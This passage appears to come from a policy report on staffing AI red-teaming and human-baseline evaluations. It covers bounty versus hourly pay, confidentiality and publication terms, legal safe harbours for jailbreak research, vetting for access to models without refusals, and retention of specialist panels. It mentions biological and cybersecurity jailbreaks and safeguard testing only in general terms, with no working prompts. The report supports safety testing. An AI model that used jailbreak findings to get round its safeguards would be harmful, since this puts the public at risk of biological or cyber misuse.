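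A specialist who could earn $150 an hour elsewhere and expects an attempt to take 20 hours would give up $3,000 in income. A $25,000 prize is then worth pursuing only if the chance of winning is above 12%, and a $50,000 prize only if it is above 6%. OpenAI's rounds in 2025 and April 2026 paid the full prize only to the first winner, so each entrant's chance falls as more people join. OpenAI may also pay smaller sums for partial success, but at its own discretion, so a careful entrant would leave them out of this calculation.

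OpenAI's rules for these two rounds also put all prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Keeping a working biological jailbreak secret is sensible, but the company could publish how many people tried and for how long without revealing anything sensitive. Unless it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a model withstood a serious attack or hardly anyone attacked it.

Published grades could replace some of the discretion. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which researchers can report through HackerOne. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Each grade is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a developer set a payment for each grade, testers would know before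 they started what a partial success was worth, and would have less to dispute afterwards.

### Going rates, and payment in credit

Few organisations publish what they pay specialists, and the rates that expert marketplaces advertise are partly meant to lure applicants. Documented pay for expert AI work is mostly between $100 and $150 an hour. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that most of the GPT-4 red teamers it interviewed had earned about $100 an hour. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its models. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, paid experienced software developers $150 an hour in a 2025 trial but later cut the rate.

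None of these figures is for virologists or exploit developers, who are scarcer than bankers, so I would treat $150 an hour as a starting point for negotiation. At that rate, the 100 hours that Anthropic once thought necessary to explore a domain would cost $15,000.

Some contributors get little or no money. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that experts wrote in 2024 to test AI models, had a $500,000 prize fund. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Everyone else whose question was accepted could be named as a co-author. The final exam has 2,500 questions, so most earned only credit. In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, leaked that access in protest. They complained that hundreds of people were testing the product for exposure instead of pay, for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI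 replied that taking part was voluntary.

Credit benefits young academics who need publications. It is worth much less to established professors, and less still when a confidentiality agreement prevents testers from describing their work. Unpaid testing also favours people with a salary and free evenings. It is fairer to offer everyone a fee and let them decline it, as OpenAI does with its outside assessors.

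### Ten specialists or one prize

Suppose an evaluator has $30,000 to find out whether a model has a universal jailbreak, and thinks the chance that it has one is 50%. A specialist who works on it for 20 hours has a 20% chance of finding the jailbreak if it exists. (The numbers are invented, and the testers search independently.)

Ten specialists at $150 an hour for 20 hours each cost $30,000. If the jailbreak exists and each specialist has an independent 20% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If nobody finds it, the chance that it exists falls from 50% to about 10%.

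A bounty pays out only if someone wins, so a prize larger than the $30,000 budget can still cost $30,000 on average. The maximum prize depends on how many people seriously try to win it.

| Arrangement | Chance of finding the jailbreak if it exists | Prize with an expected cost of $30,000 | Chance the model has one if nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee, ten people work | 89% | – | 10% |
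| Bounty, ten people work | 89% | $67,000 | 10% |
| Bounty, three people work | 49% | $123,000 | 34% |
| Bounty, one person works | 20% | $300,000 | 44% |

If all ten work equally hard, the bounty is as informative as the hourly contract, and each tester earns $3,000 on average under both. But under the bounty, each has a 4.5% chance of winning $67,000 and otherwise gets nothing for 20 hours' work. Many salaried scientists would decline that gamble, and the evaluator would not know how many had. If it considered ten, three and one serious attempts equally likely and nobody claimed the bounty, there would still be a 32% chance that the model has a universal jailbreak, about three times as high as under the hourly contract.

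This example leaves out two advantages of the bounty. The evaluator pays nothing if the model is sound, although it must keep the whole prize in reserve. The bounty can also reach a talented stranger whom no recruiter would have put on a list of ten.

A mixed contract keeps some of the benefits of paying for hours and of paying for results. The evaluator could pay the ten specialists $100 an hour, for a total of $20,000, and offer a bonus of about $22,400 for a universal jailbreak. The expected cost is still $30,000. Everyone gets paid, the evaluator can see from the logs how hard they tried, and the bonus gives them a good reason to keep going in the nineteenth hour. Google has similarly paid established hackers a retainer with bonuses for results, and one leading hacker told Sridhar and Ng that he found the arrangement attractive. An evaluator with money left over could then offer everyone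 else a bounty for finding what the ten specialists missed.

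## Contracts, confidentiality and permission to take part

Specialists who want the work and are happy with the fee may still have to decline because their employer forbids it or because the contract would bar them from ever publishing the results.

### Employer permission

Universities usually let their scientists consult, within limits. Stanford University's policy allows full-time faculty up to 13 days of consulting per academic quarter, or 104 hours at eight hours a day, with only incidental use of university facilities. The 100 hours that Anthropic once thought necessary to explore a domain would take up nearly all of that allowance, and a professor who already advises a drug company one day a week has no days left. The evaluator can spread the work over two quarters or divide it among more people.

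Universities also worry about what their scientists sign. In 1989, Stanford research fellow Mark Holodniy visited the biotechnology company Cetus to learn a technique for measuring HIV. To get in, he signed a confidentiality agreement that also gave Cetus his rights to any resulting inventions. Stanford later sued Roche, which had bought that part of Cetus's business, over the patents, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2011. University lawyers therefore have reason to read an AI developer's access agreement carefully. An evaluator can speed up the lawyers' review by claiming rights only to the test records. In its bounty policy, for example, Anthropic asks for full rights to use a report to fix vulnerabilities, but not for rights to the researcher's inventions.

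Government scientists face stricter rules. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, requires employees to get written approval before they do outside consulting, paid or unpaid. Approval lasts for a year at most, so a scientist who tests models regularly has to keep renewing it. NIH staff generally cannot consult for biotechnology companies, which would rule them out of a human baseline run by one. If the developer instead arranges the test with the agency, scientists can take part as an official duty, but the agency then chooses who takes part.

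Conflicts of interest also exclude people. In a small field, a strict version of the conflict rule for OpenAI's Red Teaming Network could exclude many of the best candidates, because companies and governments want their advice too.

The remedy for a conflict of interest depends on whom else the specialist advises. If it is a competitor, the main danger is that secrets will leak, and the evaluator can limit the specialist to testing released models or writing test questions. A specialist who advises a regulator has more to lose, because US criminal law bars government officials, including many part-time advisers, from working on official matters that affect their own financial interests. A scientist who takes a developer's fee may have to withdraw from a government committee's discussions of that developer, and some will reasonably decline the work to avoid this. For most other conflicts,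 it is enough to disclose them and publish them with the results.

### Confidentiality and the right to publish

In model testing, a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) usually covers an unreleased model's abilities, the prompts and answers, any flaws, and the developer's security arrangements. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty also covers all communications, and OpenAI warned members of its Red Teaming Network that projects might stay confidential indefinitely. A well-drafted NDA excludes anything that was already public or that the signer already knew. A virologist should check for that exception, because the model's answers will overlap with years of their own work.

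Developers have good reasons for secrecy. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that lets testers talk freely about an unreleased model could lose that protection. Ahmad and colleagues write that outside testing can be impractical for legal or intellectual-property reasons, and suggest using internal teams in those cases. Without an NDA, a developer might therefore not allow outside testing at all. Findings can also be hazardous. A working protocol for a dangerous virus is still hazardous after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced it.

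Testers have good reasons to object to confidentiality terms. Academics can't publish secret work. Security researchers have a longer-standing complaint that NDAs deprive them of credit and let companies fix flaws without telling anyone, as TechTarget described when OpenAI launched its first bounty programme in 2023. Secrecy also weakens the evidence for everyone else, because the public may hear mainly about the tests that went well if only the developer can decide which results to release.

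Separating the hazardous details from the rest can settle much of this dispute. Those details are mostly prompts and protocols, and a tester's reputation depends more on the method, the hours spent and the conclusion.

| Arrangement | What the tester can publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Everything, after a fixed period | A virus protocol is just as dangerous after the delay |
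| Publication after a fix | The flaw, once the developer has fixed it | The developer may be slow or may never fix it |
| Agreed summary | Who tested, for how long, what they tried and whether the safeguards held | The developer may press for softer wording |

Security researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for 90 days after reporting it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, sets a shorter limit for outside evaluators who test models already on the market. A developer cannot delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) without an exceptional reason, such as a finding that would increase the risk of serious harm. Many biological findings could qualify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

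By contrast, Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 sets no deadline. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation from the company.

For biology, the best choice is probably an agreed summary with a deadline for objections. The contract would keep prompts and protocols secret, name the person who can object to a sentence, and let the tester publish if no objection arrives within 30 business days. An objection should have to identify a hazard or a trade secret, since embarrassment is not reason enough. Similarly, under the Commission's chapter, outside evaluators keep control over publishing their findings when a developer attaches their reports to its own safety report.

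The NDA should also state that testers may report suspected lawbreaking. US trade-secret law already protects contractors who report it in confidence to a government official. A specialist who doesn't know this may feel trapped by the agreement or refuse to sign it.

### Terms of service and computer misuse law

A contract with the developer settles most legal questions for an invited tester. Independent researchers, and bounty hunters who break the program's rules, face more legal uncertainty. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the risks they face.

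The leading developers' terms of service forbade jailbreaking and similar tests, and let the companies close a researcher's account or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its system reproduced copyrighted images. Suspensions without refunds could cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Only three of the seven developers they examined appeared to have an appeals process.

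The threat also affected what researchers chose to study. Longpre and colleagues report that some picked safer topics or shared findings only with close contacts. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could download and test it without risking an account. Researchers may also fear hurting their chances of a job at the companies, according to a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. This evidence comes largely from informal conversations among people who already did such research, so it cannot show how many others never started.

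Two US laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is uncertain how either law applies to jailbreaking a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for a lawsuit. They also mention a petition to exempt AI bias research from Section 1201. The US Copyright Office recommended against that exemption in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms and account controls rather than copyright law.

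Criminal charges seem less likely. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. A test of whether a model gives racist hiring advice, for example, may not count as security research.

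### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two such promises.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who kept to its disclosure policy. It would treat their access as authorised, waive the terms of service that forbid the research, and make their good faith known if someone else sued them. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend their accounts, would restore any it suspended wrongly, and would not restrict research on the grounds that it was against the company's interests. Researchers would have to limit their testing to permitted systems, report flaws promptly, and stop if they came across private data.

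Developers might worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, so anyone who broke the law or misused a finding would lose it. This test works better in court than in an automated moderation system, which has to decide within seconds whether to block an account. They therefore suggest that universities or non-profit groups approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Meta had already made a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for research on its social media data. The alternative is an open appeals process after a suspension, which is easier to set up but leaves researchers locked out during the appeal.

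The most contentious point is who decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues say the company should not decide alone, because researchers who embarrass it need the protection most.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which borrowed more from software security. They proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws, with rules for researchers' conduct, and disclosure programmes that cover far more than traditional security bugs and include a legal safe harbour. They also wanted a shared system to send reports to every affected developer, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

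### Who has adopted it

OpenAI was the first to act, widening its safe harbour to cover some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. But a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer with comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Some companies helped researchers in other ways without offering this protection. Anthropic gave safety researchers $1,000 or more in free credit but still required them to follow its standard usage policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

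The European code goes further for people whom a developer accepts as outside evaluators. Developers that sign it promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing or publishing, if the evaluators follow rules much like those in the 2024 proposal. The developers must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, but this clause does not protect researchers they turn down.

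In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard AI safe harbour that companies can add to their bounty programmes. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers against claims by others. Because the wording is standard, researchers do not have to interpret a different legal text for every company. HackerOne adds in its guidance that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. It also lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations behind the policy.

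It is unclear how many companies have adopted the AI version. HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research dates from 2022 and is now the default for new programmes, but pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in only 171 of the 590 programmes (29%) visible to one researcher's account. In its policy from the same week as the audit, Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, an arrangement that Longpre and colleagues had criticised two years earlier, though it said it would generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules.

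A company cannot authorise attacks on systems that belong to someone else. HackerOne's safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. OpenAI's public bounty covers hijacked AI agents and requires anyone who tests connections to outside tools to follow the tool owners' terms (OpenAI, 2026). An evaluator testing whether an agent will break into a website should build a copy of the site.

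### Vetting and access to dangerous material

Testing biological safeguards may require a model without its usual refusals, and this is increasingly true of security testing. Anthropic set Claude Fable 5 to block penetration testing and exploit development until the company had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". An exploit developer with an ordinary account cannot see what the underlying model can do, so the evaluator has to arrange special access.

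The checks should match the level of access. The European Commission's chapter calls for background checks on contractors who could reach an unreleased model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Someone who types questions into a secure web page cannot copy the parameters, so an identity check, a personal account and complete logs may be enough. The chapter also allows a developer to send the evaluator a prepared computer or provide access at its own premises. A secure room gives the developer more control but takes more of the specialist's time. A two-day test takes four days if the specialist has to travel for a day each way.

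The evaluator also has to protect its own records, because a collection of successful biological jailbreaks would be worth stealing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), which advised the US government on biological AI models, recommended building cybersecurity alongside each new evaluation method.

Far fewer specialists can take part when the work involves classified information. A US security clearance normally requires citizenship and a government sponsor, and can take many months, so few university virologists could get one in time for a model release. One solution is to use people who already have clearance. For evaluations related to nuclear weapons, Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's warheads. Another solution is a proxy evaluation,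 which replaces the classified task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. This lets more people take part, but someone with clearance still has to judge how closely the proxy matches the classified task.

Export law can exclude foreign nationals even if they live in the United States. Showing them controlled technology counts as an export to their home country and may require a licence, though permanent residents are exempt. Published information is not controlled, and neither is most university research whose results the researchers are free to publish. A university laboratory that agrees to keep its results secret can lose this research exemption, so a strict NDA may create an export problem it did not have before.

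Governments can also suddenly restrict who may use a model. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, reported in June that the Trump administration had effectively barred everyone except US nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic later made Fable 5 available worldwide again. OpenAI's red team for GPT-4o came from 29 countries, and a similar ban would have immediately shut out every member who wasn't a US national. Evaluators that depend on foreign specialists should have a few domestic ones ready for each essential task.

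Anthropic's bounty excludes people on sanctions lists and anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions. An Iranian virologist living in Boston could therefore take part, but one living in Tehran could not.

### Contracting before the model is ready

The recruitment example assumed that 60% of qualified people get through clearance and contracting. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 85% get their employer's permission, 90% of those accept the confidentiality terms, 90% of those pass the security and nationality rules, and 87% of those finish the paperwork in time. No step loses more than 15% of the people who reach it, but together the steps remove about 40%. If better publication terms raised acceptance to 95%, and an earlier start got 97% through the paperwork in time, about 70% would get through. The evaluator would then need about 270 candidates instead of 318.

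Starting the paperwork early matters because the time for testing is short. The European code treats 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations, and a university that takes six weeks to approve a contract would miss all 20. Most of the paperwork does not depend on which model is being tested, so the evaluator can do it in advance.

| When | What to settle |
|---|---|
| First conversation | The employer's rules, consulting days left, other clients, and any nationality or residence limits |
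| Three months before testing | Standard terms, including publication rights and permission to attack the model |
| Two months before | Employer approval |
| One month before | Identity checks, accounts and a practice session on a released model |
| When the model arrives | A one-page order with the dates, hours and fee |

The standard terms should be public, so that a university's lawyers can read them before anyone signs an NDA. If several developers used the same terms, a university could approve them once.

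A specialist who needs an employer's approval may not be free to say what the work is. The evaluator should write a short, non-confidential description that an ethics office can approve before the model has a name, such as "up to 40 hours of paid testing of AI models over the next year, without university facilities". If the job later changes, the specialist may need to ask for approval again.

Each specialist also needs one named contact who can answer questions from the employer, the lawyers and the security team, and has the authority to accept small contract changes. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who applied for access and heard nothing, while people who knew someone at the company seemed to do better. A named contact gives newcomers the same advantage. The contact should have a deputy, because waiting two weeks for someone to return from holiday uses up half of a 20-day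 test.

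## Keeping specialists over repeated rounds

An evaluator may spend months finding a virologist, checking their expertise and getting their university to approve a contract. To avoid recruiting new specialists for each model, it can keep a standing panel, a group of specialists on call for repeated rounds of testing.

### A standing panel or a new search

A panel of returning specialists saves a great deal of searching. At the invented rates used for the recruitment funnel, the evaluator needs 318 candidates to get 20 finished baselines. If four-fifths of those 20 people return for the next model, the evaluator needs four newcomers, which takes about 64 candidates. Returning members already have contracts, accounts and their employers' permission, so they can start on the day the model arrives. A security researcher who was wary of the evaluator the first time may be less so after working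 with it and receiving a fee. Keeping the same judges also makes two models easier to compare, because a difference in scores is less likely to come from a harsher set of judges.

The main drawback of keeping the same specialists is familiarity. A virologist who has already seen a set of test questions may have looked up the answers since, and can no longer give a clean baseline on them. Testers who broke the last model with one trick will probably try it first on the next one. Taking part can also change what specialists think, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study that interviewed museum staff about AI in four rounds over several years, warns that the interviews may have made people pay more attention to AI and rehearse a neat story of how their views had changed.

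Members can also come to depend on the developer for income. A specialist who spends 100 hours on each of four models a year, at $150 an hour, earns $60,000 from one developer and may hesitate to write a report that could end the arrangement. Fixed terms would help, as would having someone outside the product team decide whom to reappoint.

A core of returning members plus some newcomers in every round is probably the best arrangement for most evaluators. The newcomers can take the baseline tests and attack the model without assumptions from earlier rounds, while the core judges the answers. The number of newcomers needed depends on how quickly the core shrinks.

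### How fast members leave

MABEL, the Australian survey of doctors in which Harrap and colleagues tested email reminders, is one of the few long records of a panel of busy specialists. Joyce, Scott and colleagues (2010) report in *The "Medicine in Australia: Balancing Employment and Life (MABEL)" longitudinal survey* that in 2008 the researchers invited all 54,750 doctors on a national list of those in clinical work, and 10,498 (19%) answered. The organisers invited them again every year unless they opted out. Cheng and Trivedi (2014), in *Attrition Bias in Panel Data*, followed the two largest groups for four years.

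| Year | General practitioners | Net loss since previous year | Specialists | Net loss since previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,906 | – | 4,596 | – |
| 2009 | 3,066 | 21.5% | 3,670 | 20.2% |
| 2010 | 2,824 | 7.9% | 3,367 | 8.3% |
| 2011 | 2,554 | 9.6% | 3,068 | 8.9% |

By the fourth year, 34.6% of the general practitioners and 33.2% of the specialists were missing, but more than half of that loss came in the first year. Over the next two years, the two groups together fell from 6,736 to 5,622, a loss of about 9% a year.

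That is a net figure, and it hides a good deal of coming and going. Between 23% and 32% of one year's dropouts took part again the next year. In 2010, for example, the survey had 242 fewer general practitioners than in 2009, but 270 who had missed 2009 came back, so 512 must have left. That makes the conditional attrition rate, the share of last round's participants who are missing from this one, about 17%. The same sum gives between 16% and 18% for both groups in both later years. (Cheng and Trivedi print rates of 12% to 13%, which do not fit their own counts.)

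Some of the missing doctors had probably never received the invitation. In 2010, 8.4% of doctors who had moved to a different postal area were returners, compared with 5.6% of those who had not moved. Cheng and Trivedi suggest that the survey lost contact with doctors when they moved and reached them again once the mailing list was updated. Young virologists often change institutions and lose their university email addresses when they do, so an evaluator should also ask for a personal email address.

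Doctors who had been slow to return one questionnaire were more likely to miss the next. Among general practitioners, 21.5% of the slowest quarter dropped out, compared with 14.5% of the fastest. For specialists the figures were 21.2% and 12.7%. Doctors with less than ten years' experience, those trained overseas and those who had changed address also left more often. Those who worked long hours generally did too, but Cheng and Trivedi found no clear effect of hours after accounting for other characteristics, whereas slow replies and inexperience still predicted dropout. How quickly a specialist answered the last request may therefore be a better guide to whether they will leave than how busy they are.

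Other panels have lost a similar share at the start. The Community Tracking Study, an American survey of doctors that Cheng and Trivedi cite, failed to re-interview 23% of them in its second year. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a closer parallel to AI evaluation. It asks computer scientists, economists and others for forecasts about AI roughly once a month. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by 4% between the second and third (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Low pay probably doesn't explain the first drop, since experts received $166.67 for a survey that took a median of 44 minutes, or about $227 an hour.

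About the same share of people dropped out after the first round whether the second invitation came a month or a year later. That suggests some people try the work once and decide against it. An evaluator that tests a new model every three months could therefore lose a fifth of its panel in the first quarter. Later dropout may also depend partly on the number of rounds. If 9% of the remaining panel left at each of four rounds in a year, 31% would be gone by the end of it.

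The AI panel kept a larger share of its members. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) completed both the first survey and the eighth, about nine months apart. At most 399 people in those groups could have completed the first survey, so at least 66% were still taking part. But the early surveys typically took experts less than an hour and superforecasters about an hour and a half. A round of testing that takes a week could wear people out much sooner.

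### Keeping a panel at 40

Suppose an evaluator starts with 40 specialists and loses 21% of them in the first year and 9% a year after that. It would have about 32 left after one year (40 × 0.79), 29 after two (32 × 0.91) and 26 after three. With so few people, the number left after the first year could easily be anywhere from 27 to 36 by chance.

Replacing the losses takes more recruits than the losses suggest, because new members have a first year of their own. MABEL added newly listed doctors every year. Three of the four groups that Cheng and Trivedi followed lost between 34% and 37% in their first year, and the fourth, the general practitioners who joined in 2010, lost 46%. The 2009 recruits who stayed past that point then settled down to a net loss of about 8%. With a first-year loss of 35% for recruits and 9% a year afterwards, the numbers come out like this:

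| Time since the start | Founders left | Earlier recruits left | New recruits needed to reach 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 32 | – | 8 |
| Two years | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Three years | 26 | 9 | 5 |

Over three years, the evaluator recruits 19 people to make up for the loss of 14 founders. If r people join every year, the panel eventually settles at r + 0.65r + (0.65 × 0.91)r and so on, or r × (1 + 0.65 ÷ 0.09), which is about 8.2r. Keeping the panel at 40 therefore takes about five recruits a year.

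At 16 candidates for each finisher, finding the first 40 specialists takes more than 600 names, and recruiting another 19 takes about 300 more. A specialty with 200 people worldwide cannot supply that many. An evaluator in such a field should plan for a panel of eight or ten and treat each member as very hard to replace.

The 35% may be too pessimistic for senior recruits. MABEL's new doctors were mostly young, and inexperienced doctors also left more often in the original group. The new doctors may also have been less committed, since 38% of those invited in 2009 agreed to join, twice the share in 2008. If so, an evaluator that makes it very easy to join should expect more people to leave.

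For the same reason, Cheng and Trivedi say that these additions were not strictly a refreshment sample, which would consist of new members drawn from the same population as the original panel. A refreshment sample replaces losses and lets researchers check whether the remaining members still resemble that population. If an evaluator replaces each departing professor with whichever postdoc is free, the panel's makeup changes even though it still has 40 people.

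General population panels face similar losses. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports that the Dutch LISS panel loses about 10% of its members a year and recruits a refreshment sample every two years. An evaluator should probably recruit every year, because checks and contracts take months and a small panel cannot absorb two years of losses.

### When changing members look like changing opinions

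Economists have long had this problem with panels of professional forecasters, whose members come and go. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, documented it in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey. They warn that a change in the average forecast combines the effects of forecasters changing their minds and of different people answering.

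The same thing can happen when experts rate how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Suppose seven experts on a panel of ten give a model 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and three sceptics give it 0, for an average of 1.4. If the sceptics then leave and the other seven give the next model an average of 1.8, the panel's average rises, even though the experts who rated both models lowered their average from 2 to 1.8.

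Something like this may have happened in the museum study, which began with 23 people in 2023 and had 19 in 2026. The only two collection researchers had left, and one had been among the strongest critics of AI. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* therefore cautions that resistance may have seemed to soften partly because critics had left.

Engelberg and colleagues recommend following each forecaster's own predictions over time. Anyone who wants an average should calculate it only for people who answered in every period being compared. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it repeated a question about how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 is a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes in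 membership cannot explain those increases, but the method leaves out what the departed members would have said.

Evaluators can do the same by reporting two figures for each model, one for the whole panel and one for the members who also tested the previous model. When the figures conflict, the second better indicates whether the models differ. It will be imprecise with only six or seven returning members, so the report should also show how each returning member's rating changed.

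Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, found that turnover can also have a large effect on how well standard methods of combining forecasts perform. But heavy losses do not always spoil a result. Cheng and Trivedi used MABEL to estimate how doctors' earnings rise with their hours. With standard methods, they found that general practitioners who worked 10% more hours earned about 4% more, with or without an adjustment for the missing doctors. For specialists, the standard estimates ranged from just under 2% to about 3.5%, depending on the method, and a newer method gave about 1%. The effect of attrition depends on the question, so an evaluator cannot judge it from the number of people lost.

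### What persuades people to stay

The cheapest way to keep members is to let them return after they miss a round. Some panels, such as the German GESIS Panel used in *A Longitudinal Framework for Predicting Nonresponse in Panel Surveys* (2019), do not let people rejoin after dropping out. MABEL's losses imply that a panel of 40 would fall to 26 after three years, or to about 22 if everyone who missed a year were removed. An evaluator should let a virologist with a grant deadline or a new baby skip a round, and send the next invitation as usual. Contracts and identity checks should stay valid during the break so that the returning member does not have to repeat the paperwork.

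The main guide to other retention methods is *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* (Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on long-running surveys. Older people answering questions about their health differ greatly from exploit developers, but some of the evidence comes from experiments, while little of the evidence about specialists does.

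Reminders have the strongest support. Extra contacts generally raise response rates in phone, paper and online surveys. Some studies of newsletters found no effect, while others found that versions written for a particular group helped. Birthday and holiday cards are popular (19 of 26 studies at one workshop used them), but a review of 141 studies linked them only weakly to participation, so evaluators have better uses for their time.

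A lighter workload would probably help more. In one survey, interviewers asked people at the end of the first round how burdened they felt. Of those who said "not at all", 72% took part in the second round, compared with 62% of those who felt a little burdened and 52% of those who felt somewhat or very burdened. The gap between the least and most burdened groups was still 19 points in the fourth round. People who feel burdened may differ in other ways, so cutting the work might not close the gap. Even so, an evaluator can let members choose between, say, a five-hour and a 20-hour assignment, and can give the tedious parts to a model or a generalist.

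Extra money matters less for retention than for recruitment. Wagner and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which a larger payment raised participation only among people who had missed the previous round. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, a study of online crowdworkers, found no significant effect of pay on retention, though shorter gaps between sessions seemed to help. This is no reason to pay members less, because specialists who turn down a week's consulting have more at stake than crowdworkers, who can leave for another task within minutes. The experiment does suggest spending any extra money on people who have lapsed. Members might learn to hold out for a better offer, but another study in the review found no sign that people who received extra money after refusing delayed their answers in later rounds.

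Prepayment works well with strangers, but the case for it is also weaker among members, who have less reason to doubt the next fee once several have arrived on time. Wagner and colleagues describe the evidence from repeated surveys as mixed. In a 2025 study, paying in advance brought higher participation, but consistently paying afterwards was more cost-effective and retained people better. A retainer might keep people through a quarter with little work, though the evidence for that is indirect.

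A poor score on a human baseline test can put specialists off taking part again. Many of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test would dislike learning that a chatbot had outscored them. The evaluator should tell people beforehand that the test is extremely hard and let them decide whether to see their score. Anyone who sees their score should also see the group's average.

Specialists also like to know what came of their work, as the bug hunters' complaints about slow replies suggest. A short message saying that a finding led to a new filter, or why it did not, takes a few minutes. Credit probably does the most to keep young academics. The evidence for feedback and credit comes mostly from what people say they value rather than from comparisons of who stayed.

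### Distress from adversarial work

Some people leave because the work upsets them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming differs from reading disturbing material because the tester helps to create it. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, a tester may have to take on the views and coded language of a white supremacist. The paper cites interviews and press accounts in which red teamers describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

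Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed physical signs of stress when they gave a computer-generated woman electric shocks, even though they knew the shocks were fake. The reaction was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

It is unclear how common such distress is among red teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little research on it. The red teamers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Most of the worrying accounts concern violence, abuse and hatred. A virologist who checks a protocol for missing steps sees nothing gruesome, though spending weeks on how to start an epidemic could trouble anyone. Security researchers who attack software for a living may find red teaming much like their usual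 work.

According to an interview study that Pendse and colleagues cite, the better people were at red teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. If that holds for specialists, the most skilled may be the first to leave, and later models would then look safer because their testers were less skilled.

Pendse and colleagues borrow remedies from actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. After playing a disturbing character, actors "de-role" with a routine that separates them from the part, then talk about the experience with others. A red teamer working from home could use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it before joining a paid half-hour call with colleagues. Managers of therapists try to give each therapist a mix of cases, and an evaluator can likewise alternate weeks of attacks with weeks of writing questions.

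None of these remedies has been tested in a trial with red teamers. The closest evidence comes from content moderators. In one study, moderators who talked to colleagues had lower distress, as did those with mental health services available, but using the services made no significant difference. Some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared their employer would find out, and others did not want to burden a counsellor with what they had seen. An evaluator should therefore pay for care from an independent provider who knows this kind of work and reports nothing to the evaluator. Contractors need this most, because they often get no health benefits from the client.

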